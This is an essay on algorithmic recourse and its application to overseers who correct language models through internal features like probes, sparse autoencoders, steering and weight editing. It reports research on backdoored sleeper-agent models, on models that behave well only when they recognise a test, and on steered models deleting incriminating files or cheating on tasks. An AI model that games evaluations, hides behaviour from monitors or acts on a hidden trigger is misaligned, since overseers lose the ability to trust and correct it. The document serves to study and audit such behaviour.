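# Algorithmic recourse and the correction of AI models through their internal features

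## Background: recourse for people and interventions inside models

Algorithmic recourse is the set of actions by which a person can change a model's unfavourable decision. In the standard example, a bank feeds a loan applicant's salary, savings and debts into a statistical model, the output is a refusal, and the applicant wants to know what to do before applying again. Most of the research concerns lending, though hiring, bail and medical treatment raise the same problem.

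Like a person seeking recourse, an overseer (a developer, auditor or expert user who inspects a model and may intervene to correct it) wants a different output. But the overseer can also change the model's internal computation. Research on how to do that developed separately, and few publications connect it with recourse. A theorem about loan applicants is therefore a reason to look for the same effect inside a model, but someone still has to check that the effect is there.

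### From explanations to actions

The study of recourse began with a legal argument by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017). In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, they claimed that the European Union's data protection regulation gives people no binding right to an explanation of automated decisions. They added that explaining a model's inner workings would help few people anyway, since a modern model may contain millions of interacting variables. They proposed instead the counterfactual explanation, which states how the inputs would have to differ for the decision to change. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have offered the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000.

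In Wachter and colleagues' formal definition, an explanation lists some variables with their actual values and gives other values under which the score would have changed, while "all other variables had remained constant", a condition that later became important. Many such explanations are true of any one refusal, so they preferred those that change the values as little as possible. They also said that the approach needs no knowledge of cause and effect in the world. This is an advantage for explaining a decision, because one can work out what a model would output at a given salary and balance without knowing whether salaries affect balances. But they also wanted explanations to help people get a better result next time, for which cause and effect matter a good deal.

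A more immediate difficulty is that the smallest change might be to become younger. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, dealt with this by restricting the search to changes that a person can make. They defined recourse as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model. A feature is actionable if the actor in question can change it directly, as an applicant can close a credit card account. Age is immutable in their scheme, and some features move only one way: people can earn a doctorate but cannot lose it. The task is then to

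minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x).

Here x is the applicant's list of features, a is a list of changes to them, A(x) contains the changes open to this applicant, and f is the model, with +1 meaning approval. Ustun and colleagues worked with linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. In their experiments, standard optimisation software took under a tenth of a second to return either the easiest action or a proof that no action exists. The proof is the more unusual result, and it establishes more than a failed search, which may have missed an action.

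"Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification" suggests that lenders give the people they refuse a "flipset", a list of alternative changes that would each reverse the decision. Lenders would include it in the notices that US law already requires them to send to these people. In the paper's hypothetical example, an applicant could reverse the refusal by going from five credit cards to three, cutting a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account.

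The expression x + a assumes that changing one feature leaves every other feature the same. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, objected that this is seldom true. People who earn more tend to save more, and an action that ignores such links may require too much effort or fail to change the decision. All three also co-wrote the field's main survey, *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2022). It distinguishes explanations, which describe where a person needs to get to, from recommendations, which describe how to get there. Most of the more than fifty papers it tabulates produce explanations.

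### The loan example and structural causal models

An example from Karimi and colleagues illustrates the objection. A bank grants a loan when salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 saved, which gives 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000, or $25,000 too little. In the nearest counterfactual explanation, the applicant has another $5,000 in savings. In another, savings stay the same and the salary is $100,000.

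If home-seekers save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to their savings. The score rises by 10,000 for the salary and 15,000 for the savings, and the bank approves. Someone who read only the second explanation would have waited for a $25,000 raise. Whether a $10,000 raise is easier to get than $5,000 in savings depends on the person and on how one measures effort. By the measure Karimi and colleagues used, the raise takes about half as much effort.

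To reason about such cases in general they used a structural causal model, a set of equations saying how each variable arises from its causes and from outside noise. This one has two equations:

salary := U₁

savings := 0.3 × salary + U₂

The terms U₁ and U₂ stand for everything the model leaves out. The sign := shows the direction of causation, which a correlation between salary and savings would not show. Salary helps determine savings, so a raise changes the balance, but a deposit does not change the salary.

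An action is then a change to the equations. The do-operator, written do(salary := 85,000), deletes the equation for salary, puts the constant 85,000 in its place and leaves the equation for savings as it was. Working out what this does for one particular applicant takes three steps:

1. Abduction recovers the noise terms from what the bank can observe. U₁ is 75,000. Thirty per cent of that is 22,500, and the applicant has 25,000, so U₂ is 2,500.
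2. Action replaces the equation for salary with the constant 85,000.
3. Prediction runs the altered equations with the recovered noise. Savings come to 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000, and the score to 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

Abduction makes the answer specific to the applicant. The extra 2,500 might reflect thrift or an inheritance, and it stays with the applicant after the raise. Someone who skipped this step and assumed the average noise of zero would predict savings of 25,500 and a score of 212,500, and would wrongly conclude that the raise is not enough. The procedure requires correct equations and no hidden common causes, and neither condition is often met outside invented examples.

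The do-operator performs a hard intervention, which fixes a variable at a chosen value and cuts it off from its causes. Applied to savings, it would hold the balance at $30,000 whatever happened to the salary. A soft intervention adds to a variable while its causes continue to act on it. A gift of $5,000 from relatives is a soft intervention, because the applicant goes on saving. Both interventions give a balance of $30,000 at first, but after a later raise of $10,000, the balance is still $30,000 in the hard case and $33,000 in the soft one.

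An actor can only sometimes choose between a hard and a soft intervention. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a rice grower whose fields get colder with altitude. A climate-controlled greenhouse is a hard intervention because it fixes the temperature, which cancels the effect of altitude. An insulin injection can only be soft, because it adds to the insulin in a patient's blood and cannot switch off the body's own regulation.

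When variables depend on one another, some can change even though nobody can act on them directly. A credit score is mutable but not actionable, because it changes when the applicant pays off debts but nobody can simply set it. Writers on optimisation also tend to merge feasibility with plausibility. An action is feasible if the actor can carry it out, and a resulting state is plausible if it could arise in the ordinary course of things. A higher credit score is plausible for the applicant because similar people may well have one, but raising it directly is not feasible.

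### Internal features

The variables in the loan example have names, and the bank can read their values off a form. The variables inside a neural network have no such labels. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, which are different for every input. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same from one input to the next.

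In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each token has a vector called the residual stream. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds to it. Attention modules bring in information from other tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at a single position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream at any layer as the initial vector plus everything earlier components have added. Later components work from that sum, so a change at one layer can affect everything after it.

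Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour through its internal computations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. Researchers can take the network apart and ask what each part does, or begin with a concept, such as refusal or honesty, and look for the part that corresponds to it. Single neurons are poor units for either approach because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis.

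Researchers look for internal features, which are directions or subspaces in a model's activations that they take to represent concepts. If φ is such a direction and h is the activation vector for some input, the product φᵀh measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h should push the output towards the concept. This works for many concepts, though researchers have also found representations that no single direction captures. Even a direction that reliably makes a model refuse requests may not be the only place where the model represents refusal.

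Researchers can find a direction with a linear probe. They collect activations from inputs with and without some property, then train a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's weights give the direction. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it, since a layer may carry information that no later layer uses. A sensible check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much less accurate it is.

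A probe can be very accurate without showing whether the model uses the information the probe reads, as in an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues that Barez and colleagues recount. The model under study behaved normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024 in the prompt, set off a hidden harmful policy. The researchers recorded activations as the model answered yes or no to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and took the difference between the activations for the two answers as their direction. The examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. That is good enough for an alarm, but it does not show whether moving the activations along the same direction would stop the behaviour.

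Probes need a concept to start from. A sparse autoencoder does not: it is a trained tool that rewrites activations as a small number of active features, and people work out afterwards what the features mean. An encoder turns the activation vector h into a much longer vector z, and a decoder D turns z back into an approximation of h. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second, weighted by λ, pushes most entries of z to zero, so that only a few features are active for any one token. Each entry of z has its own direction in the decoder, and that direction is a candidate internal feature. Researchers name it by looking at the passages of text that activate it most. The set of features can vary with the random seed of the training run, whereas a bank defines inputs such as salary in advance.

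### Ways of changing a model

Overseers have several means of intervening, and these differ in what they alter and in how long the alteration stays.

Ablation removes something from a model's activations during a run. An overseer can set a component's output to zero or to its average value, or can delete a single direction w from the activation vector h by subtracting h's projection onto w. The weights don't change, so the effect ends when the overseer stops applying the ablation. If performance on a task drops, that is evidence that the model was using what was removed. If performance stays the same, that is weaker evidence that the model wasn't using it, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

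Activation patching also replaces activations during a single run, but with values from another input. A researcher might run the model on two prompts that differ in one fact, copy one layer's activations from the first run into the second, and check whether the second answer changes to match the first. Researchers use patching mainly to diagnose which components contribute to an effect.

Steering changes a model's output by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. The activation h becomes h + αv, where v is the vector and α sets its strength. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then backs down when the patient blames stress. To correct this, an overseer would write pairs of texts in which the assistant stands by its assessment in one and backs down in the other. The overseer would record the model's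 activations for each text at a chosen layer, average the differences within pairs, and add the resulting vector at that layer for every token the model generates. Steering does not change the weights, so the old behaviour returns when the vector is removed.

Under the definitions from the loan example, patching a component and setting it to zero are both hard interventions, because the new value no longer depends on the earlier layers. Steering is a soft intervention, because it adds a vector to h, which still depends on the earlier layers. This correspondence is an inference from the definitions, and experiments on loan applicants provide no evidence for or against it.

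Weight editing changes the model itself, so an edit is present in every later run. In ROME, researchers add noise to the input, then restore the clean activations of one MLP at a time to see which one brings back the original answer. They treat that MLP as where the model stores the fact, and make a small, calculated change to one of its weight matrices. A newer method, PISCES, starts from sparse autoencoder features for an unwanted concept, finds the MLP weight vectors that activate them, and rewrites those vectors with the features turned negative. Barez and colleagues report that PISCES brought accuracy on the target concept close to chance while preserving general abilities. ROME and other early methods did more harm to the rest of the model.

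Further training also alters the weights, often all of them. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or reward the answers they prefer, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights. The developers choose the data and the target, but the procedure determines which internal features change. The new weights remain until someone trains the model again, and later training, even on an unrelated task, sometimes brings back behaviour that safety training had suppressed.

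An overseer with these tools still has to decide where to use them. The overseer must first establish what can be acted on, because a probe may pick out a direction the model never uses. The next step is to consider what else a change would affect. In the loan example these dependencies helped, because savings rose along with the salary, but changing an internal feature could just as easily alter something the overseer wanted to leave alone. Finally, the overseer must decide what counts as success. An applicant can stop when the bank approves the loan, but an overseer who sees a better output does not yet know whether the fault behind the old one is gone.

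## How far the comparison between applicants and overseers holds

The argument for applying recourse research to overseers is that their position resembles that of applicants. An overseer wants a model to behave differently, and an explanation helps only so far as it leads to that change. The overseer intervenes on something inside the model, much as an applicant intervenes on a salary or a debt. Internal features also depend on one another, as savings depend on salary. If these similarities hold, the constraints that researchers found for applicants should apply to overseers too: they will be unable to change some features, and changing any other feature will have effects beyond that feature.

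The argument matches each part of the loan example with something in or around a neural network.

| In recourse | For an overseer | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Developer, auditor or expert user | An overseer with the weights can try a change on a copy |
| Input features, such as salary | Internal features, such as a direction for refusal | The bank defines its inputs, while interpreters construct internal features |
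| Decision rule | The layers that turn features into an output | A developer can retrain them |
| Causal structure of the world | The model's own computation | An overseer can record the computation and run it again |
| Desired decision | Desired behaviour | An applicant needs one new decision, an overseer usually needs many |

For applicants, the bank's formula and the world are separate systems. If the bank changes its formula, people still save 30% of their salaries, at least until they learn of the new rule. In a neural network, the same layers link the features to one another and produce the output. A developer who retrains a model to change its decisions therefore also changes the dependencies among its features, and has to measure them again.

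### Interventions and dependencies

Overseers intervene in the sense defined in the loan example when they use steering, ablation or patching. Retraining fits that definition less well, because the developer never sets a chosen feature to a chosen value.

Both settings have dependencies, but in different places. In recourse, the causal links that matter are absent from the prediction model, as König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup point out in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021). The bank's formula does not include the link between salary and savings, so someone has to study applicants to predict the effect of a raise.

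An overseer studies the model. Leaving aside what attention brings in from other tokens, two layers change the residual stream as follows:

h₁ = h₀ + g₁(h₀)

h₂ = h₁ + g₂(h₁)

Here h₀ represents the input, and g₁ and g₂ are the functions that the layers compute. Suppose the overseer steers after the first layer, replacing h₁ with h₁ + αv. The vector after the second layer then changes by

αv + [g₂(h₁ + αv) − g₂(h₁)].

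The term αv is what the overseer added, and the bracket is the second layer's response to it. That response corresponds to the $3,000 of extra savings that came with the loan applicant's $10,000 raise. The overseer can calculate the response by running the model twice, with and without αv, and subtracting, whereas someone had to estimate the applicant's extra savings from data about other people.

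These equations have no noise terms apart from the input, so the counterfactual procedure is much simpler than in the loan example. Abduction, the step that recovered the applicant's unexplained $2,500 in savings, just means reusing the prompt. If the model picks its tokens partly at random, the overseer also has to keep the random draws the same or make the model always take the most probable token.

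This gives the overseer an advantage over the applicant, but only for raw activations. An overseer thinks in concepts such as age and risk, and is often unsure how these depend on one another inside the model, even when every activation has been recorded.

### Features that an interpreter has to construct

An applicant who pays off a debt knows that it was a debt, but an overseer who changes an internal feature is less certain what it represents. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (January 2026), gives the example of a neuron in a medical model that activates when the patient is 72. The neuron might respond to age, to risk factors of any kind, or to numbers above 50. An overseer who assumes it detects age and removes it to correct an age bias might also remove the model's legitimate assessment of risk. Barez proposes testing what the neuron responds to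 with invented patients, such as a young one with many risk factors and an old one with few.

Recourse research offers little help when an overseer misidentifies a feature, because its methods start with variables that are already defined. An applicant can misjudge how a higher salary will affect their savings, and an overseer can similarly misjudge the effects of changing a feature. But the overseer can also be wrong about what the feature represents. The intervention may then change the activations exactly as calculated, yet alter something other than what the overseer intended.

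### Retraining, copying and undoing

Ustun and colleagues defined recourse relative to a fixed model. If no action available to an applicant would change the decision, the applicant can only contest it or go to another lender. A developer in the same position can retrain the model. But some overseers, such as a doctor who uses a hospital's diagnostic system or an outside auditor who can only send it prompts, have little more power over the model than an applicant has over the bank's formula.

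Another difference, at least as important, is that an overseer with the weights can copy the model, run the same input with and without a change, and throw the copy away if the result is bad. An applicant can't first take a raise in a copy of their life to see whether the bank would approve the loan. Recourse researchers therefore have to predict the effect of an action before anyone takes it, which is largely why they need causal equations.

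An overseer can also undo a change after release. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that in a narrow set of cases it would steer one of its models, without telling the user, to keep the model from helping people develop competing advanced models. After a strong negative reaction, the company dropped the practice within 48 hours, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a review on the forum LessWrong, and began visibly switching those users to a different model. Removing a steering vector is far easier than, say, returning to a job one has left, but it doesn't help users who received steered answers in the meantime.

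So far the overseer seems much better placed than the applicant, but the wider scope of the overseer's change is a disadvantage. An applicant's raise only has to change one decision, and it leaves other people's applications as they were. An edit to a model's weights can affect inputs that the overseer never tried. Testing the edit on a copy of the model shows what it does to the tested inputs but gives weaker evidence about the rest. The closest equivalent in lending would be a change to the bank's formula, which most recourse research holds fixed.

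Some results about algorithmic recourse apply to correcting a model better than others. Results that depend on variables influencing one another have a counterpart inside a model, because its features also influence one another. A developer can try more than once and can change the rule, so results that assume an applicant can do neither don't apply to developers, though they may describe a user or an outside auditor fairly well.

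### Audit and recourse

The comparison also depends on the assumption that overseers want to act. König and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, arguing that audit and recourse require different explanations. An auditor checks whether a model is fair and whether it behaves sensibly on unusual inputs, and so needs an explanation that is as faithful to the model as possible. A recommendation to an applicant should instead omit features that the applicant cannot change, account for causal links that the model does not contain, and suggest only realistic combinations of changes.

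König and colleagues give the example of an insurer that predicts how risky a driver is. Defensive drivers tend to choose minivans, and the insurer can't observe defensiveness, so its model gives minivan owners better scores. An auditor needs to know this, but the insurer shouldn't offer it to customers as advice, because buying a minivan doesn't make anyone a better driver. König and colleagues would therefore give customers only recommendations that reduce their real risk as well as their predicted risk, and supply audit explanations to those who ask for them. They add that the two kinds of explanation converge when a model can predict accurately from the causes of an outcome alone.

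Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that understanding should come first even for the people affected by a decision. They imagine a bank that refuses a 65-year-old applicant mainly because of age. The explanation "If you were five to ten years younger" gives the main reason, but the applicant can't act on it except perhaps by contesting the decision. "If you had $50,000 less debt and earned $20,000 more" gives the applicant something to do but hides the main reason. They also defend counterfactuals that could never come true, arguing that if a bank trained its model in a way that lets age fall while everything else stays the same, an accurate explanation of the model should let age fall too.

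This objection is serious for an overseer, who has to find a fault before correcting it. An auditor who looked only at features that are easy to steer, and only at internal states that arise in ordinary use, could miss the feature that causes the fault, just as the bank's advice about debt leaves out age. The constraints from recourse research are therefore better suited to choosing a correction than to deciding where to look for faults.

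Two of Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's other objections apply differently when a developer is the one acting. They object that recourse shifts responsibility onto the applicant, as if a landlord who broke fire regulations told the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had owned less furniture. This objection is much weaker against a developer who corrects a model, because the developer is in the landlord's position. Their worry about "explanation hacking" applies more strongly. A single decision may have thousands of true counterfactual explanations, and whoever searches among them can stop at a convenient one. An overseer can likewise try many vectors, layers and strengths until one gives the expected result.

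### Tests that suppress evaluation awareness

Anthropic has run a series of experiments that intervene on a model solely to audit it. They study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it identifies a situation as a test, safety tests will make it look better than it is.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports on 100 invented scenarios that each gave the model an opportunity for misconduct, such as deleting incriminating files while logging was off. The model took no misaligned action in any of them. More than 80% of the time, its output also expressed a suspicion that it was being tested.

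To test whether the good behaviour depended on the suspicion, the researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent it. Ten came from sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". For the other four, they took the difference in activations between paired prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. They steered the model in the opposite direction to each vector at every token.

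All 14 vectors reduced how often the model voiced the suspicion. Some also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, though most vectors produced them in 1–5% of scenarios or none. Since any strong disturbance might make a model misbehave, the researchers also steered with ten random sparse autoencoder features at the same magnitude, which produced no misaligned actions. The rate of misaligned actions rose from zero to a few per cent on 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero on a set about financial crime. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness.

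The random features make it unlikely that the effect was mere disruption, but they don't rule it out. In one transcript, the steered model deleted files without any of the reasoning that usually accompanies an unsteered model's misconduct. Anthropic acknowledged that the steering might have damaged the model's reasoning, and that a vector might mix evaluation awareness with a tendency towards ethical behaviour. The researchers also tuned the steering strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without garbling the output, and such freedom makes explanation hacking possible. The random features partly guard against this, because the researchers applied them at the strength already chosen for the others.

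These interventions change internal features without correcting the model. The steered model behaves worse than the original, and nobody would want to deploy it. The original output was already acceptable, so the experiment would make no sense as recourse. It worked as an audit because it gave the researchers evidence about how far to trust the original result.

Anthropic ran the same test on a copy of the model saved before training had finished. Suppressing evaluation awareness caused more misaligned actions in this earlier copy than in the final model. Anthropic inferred that later training had improved the model's behaviour partly for reasons unrelated to evaluation awareness. Steering therefore helped to show that some of the correction made by training was genuine.

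An audit of this kind is free of some constraints on recourse, such as the need to find the smallest or easiest change. But the internal state the researchers produced still had to be plausible, because they used the steered model to stand in for the model in real use. If steering produces activations that never occur in real use, the resulting behaviour is weak evidence of how the model behaves in deployment. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's defence of impossible counterfactuals concerns what a model computes from any given input, not how it behaves in the world, so it does not cover this case.

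Anthropic has continued the tests on later models, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on them. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Opus 4.6* that in February 2026 suppression modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6. In June Anthropic reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 could apparently distinguish tests from real use in most cases, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, places the analysis of internals under the reliability of the alignment assessment, where one would expect an audit.

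The published evidence for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, comes from reading the model's internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts and a judge scored them from 1 to 10. 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, meaning that the readouts connected evaluation awareness to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Suppressing the awareness is one way to find out. Readouts alone can't easily answer the question, because they don't show what the model would have done without the awareness.

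An outside tester can't suppress a model's internal features and can act on it only through its inputs, as an applicant does with a bank's model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice took a task on which Claude models often cheat and added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 53% of runs with it and 57% without it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, evaluation awareness affects Fable 5.2 much more than its predecessor, at least on that task.

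### Barez's proposal for correction by experts

Barez's research agenda is the nearest existing proposal to recourse for overseers. It describes a system through which an expert with no knowledge of neural networks could question a model, find a mistake and have it corrected. Barez considers interpretability incomplete if it lets people inspect a model but not correct it, and proposes judging an interpretation by whether an intervention based on it fixes the problem.

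In the main example, a general practitioner uses a model for diagnosis and asks why it made a suggestion. The system answers that the model linked the patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, which is common in that age group. The doctor knows that this patient belongs to a smaller group in which the assumption fails, and asks for a correction. A second language model, which Barez calls the agent, then takes five steps:

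1. It turns the doctor's objection into a hypothesis about which internal components hold the faulty assumption.
2. It locates the features, neurons or circuits responsible for the association.
3. It tries several editing methods in parallel, predicts their side effects, and selects the one that corrects the error with the least damage.
4. It applies the edit permanently, so that the model does not repeat the mistake.
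5. It reports what changed and checks both that the correction generalises and that it has not gone too far. The model should still consider iron deficiency in other patients.

Choosing an edit in this way resembles the problem that Ustun and colleagues set for applicants. An applicant looks for the action that achieves the desired result with the least effort, and here the aim is to achieve it with the least damage to the rest of the model. Barez also wants graphs of how concepts feed into one another, so that the agent can predict what else a change will affect. A structural causal model serves the same purpose for an applicant.

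However, the result an overseer wants is harder to state than a loan approval. When a doctor says the model gives too much weight to age, someone has to decide how much weight would be right. Removing age entirely would be a mistake in medicine. Barez would have the agent ask the doctor to clarify.

A mistaken correction does more harm if it is permanent. Barez presents permanence as a benefit, because a doctor who corrects the model for one patient improves it for all similar patients, though the agenda acknowledges that permanent changes can compound. If the doctor is wrong, or the agent misreads the doctor's objection, the correction would make the model worse for all those patients.

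The method of checking corrections may also be unreliable. In another of Barez's examples, the doctor finds that a patient's hair colour influenced a recommendation about surgery. A third model, the investigator, answers questions about the first model's activations. The system adjusts the first model's weights until the investigator answers "no" when asked whether hair colour is influencing the decision. It then verifies the correction by asking the investigator the same question on test cases. But an adjustment that only hides the influence from the investigator would also pass this check, much as a customer can get a better insurance score by buying a minivan without driving any better. A more independent test would be to change the hair colour in a patient's record and see whether the recommendation changes. Barez plans separate research on verification and side effects, and describes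 the proposal as an agenda, not a finished system, so it is not yet evidence that such corrections work.

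## Which internal features an overseer can act on

The agent in Barez's proposal must choose what to change inside a model, and only some of what it finds will be worth trying to change. Recourse researchers already sort an applicant's features by whether anyone can act on them. Karimi and colleagues use three classes: immutable variables, such as race; mutable but non-actionable variables, such as credit score; and actionable variables, such as bank balance.

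They illustrate the middle class with a German data set on credit risk, treating gender as immutable, age as something that can only increase, loan size as actionable, and repayment period as mutable but not actionable. The model rated a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months as a risk. The easiest way for him to change that rating was to wait a year and borrow $800 less, which would in turn shorten the repayment period to 22 months. A method that ignored the link between loan size and repayment period would have recommended waiting six years.

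An immutable variable also restricts what the applicant can do to its causes. In this scheme, changing birthplace would also change race, so birthplace has to be immutable too. A credit score doesn't restrict action on its causes, since that is the only way to raise it.

Even an actionable variable may be open to change only under some condition. Karimi and colleagues list four things that such a condition can depend on:

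1. The variable's own current value. People can add to their age but not reduce it.
2. The current value of another variable. Someone on a temporary visa cannot apply for credit.
3. The variable's own value after the action. A patient may have heart surgery only if continued smoking will not bring the illness back.
4. The value of another variable after an action. A patient may have heart surgery only once medicine has brought their blood pressure under control.

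Karimi and colleagues drew up these classes and conditions for applicants, so applying them to a model is an inference. Some carry over easily. For example, removing a sparse autoencoder feature from a token's activations does nothing if the feature is inactive there, because its value is already zero. Almost nothing inside a model is immutable for its developer, who can change even the weights. Whether a feature is actionable for a given overseer depends on access to the internals, which the overseer needs to change the feature directly, and on causal leverage, which means that changing the feature changes the output.

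### Who can read and change a model's internals

A particular applicant may be unable to take an action that most applicants can. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) separates hard constraints, which determine what a given person can change, from soft constraints, which reflect how difficult that person finds each change. In its experiments, recommendations failed to reverse the decision or led to implausible profiles more often under hard constraints than under soft ones. An overseer's role is like a hard constraint because it determines which features the overseer can edit.

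*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access for outside evaluators. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out an answer. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities of possible next tokens. White-box access covers all activations and gradients, and lets the evaluator train the model further. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as each internal number changes, and is the main tool for finding features that strongly affect the output.

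Being able to read activations is not the same as being able to change them. An interface that returns activations is enough for training a probe, but steering needs one that also accepts altered activations and completes the run with them. Roughly, the usual positions are these:

| Role | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, activations, gradients, earlier copies of the model | All internals, and the training itself |
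| Auditor with white-box access | Activations and gradients | Activations, and a copy's weights through further training |
| Auditor with black-box access | Outputs, sometimes the chain of thought | Inputs |
| Company running a model with downloadable weights | Weights, activations and gradients | Its own copy |
| Company using a model over an API | Outputs | Instructions, filters and tools around the model |
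| User | Outputs | Prompts |

A company that deploys a model through an API, an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs, can still change the system's behaviour a good deal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists system prompts, filters, tools and sources of retrieved documents among the settings that can alter behaviour without changing the model. The company can use these settings to stop a bad output from reaching anyone, but it can't remove the internal cause.

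For a user, internal features are mutable but not actionable. The user can't set an activation directly, but every prompt changes the activations, and one well-chosen sentence can change them usefully. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) gave three language models false statements about a country's customs (for example, that people in Indonesia open gifts as soon as they receive them) and then asked for advice. Depending on the model, 15% to 48% of answers followed the real custom when the prompt only stated the false one, and 43% to 91% did when the prompt also expressed doubt about it.

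### The terms for outside evaluators in 2026

At the end of 2025, outside auditors had little more access to AI models than users did. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most evaluators in December 2025 had only black-box access and depended on the companies' goodwill to get it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the deepest technical access outside evaluators had to OpenAI's GPT-5 before release was to an API with the safety filters off, or to a version without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Evaluators can use such a version to see what the model would do if it did not refuse, but they can't use it to find the feature behind refusal.

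Companies have reasons to limit access to their models' internals. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities alone can be enough to work out a model's internal dimensions, and that evaluators who can train a model further may learn how to get round its safeguards. They think interfaces that withhold the weights, together with precautions common in other industries, can address most of these risks. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that providers will not open their models' internals while doing so risks exposing trade secrets. It proposes running evaluations on secure hardware, through a standard interface that gives evaluators the signals they need and keeps the weights hidden.

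Law and policy are vague about how much access evaluators should get. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should give evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access for a model with a significant jump in capability, and white-box access for a step change.

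Outside evaluators' access to AI models widened during 2026, mostly through voluntary agreements. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit evaluator, examine their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. In May the evaluator Apollo Research (2026) argued that reading chains of thought would not be enough, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there. Apollo asked for white-box access so that outsiders could steer models during alignment tests, as Anthropic does.

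In September the leaders of several companies promised outside evaluators access like that of employees. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking that evaluators keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose what access they had. Apollo Research complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) about the timing of access as well as its depth, since evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. An evaluator with only the final version could not have repeated Anthropic's comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier copy.

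Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but judges that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. For correcting a model, it matters a good deal whether "employee-like access" includes the tools that employees use to change activations, which is unclear from the term alone.

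### Features that detect a behaviour without controlling it

Researchers usually look for features that are active when a behaviour occurs, then steer with them or remove them as if activity were evidence of control. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses a version of the following example to explain why this can mislead. Suppose a model stores the same number in two places and only ever uses the second copy. A probe on the first copy would predict the output perfectly, but changing that copy would not change the output.

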